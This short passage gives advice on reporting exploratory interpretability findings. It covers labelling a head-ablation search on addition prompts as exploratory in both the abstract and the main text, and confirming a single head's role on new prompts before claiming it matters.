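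Exploratory results don't need intervals if the author labels them as exploratory and makes no claim about other prompts. The label should appear in both the abstract and the main text, since Joshi and colleagues found overstated wording about equally often in both. One sentence can be enough: "In an exploratory search, we ablated 1,024 heads once each on 50 addition prompts, and head 14.3 had the largest drop." To claim later that head 14.3 matters for addition, the author needs to test only that head and its controls on new prompts.
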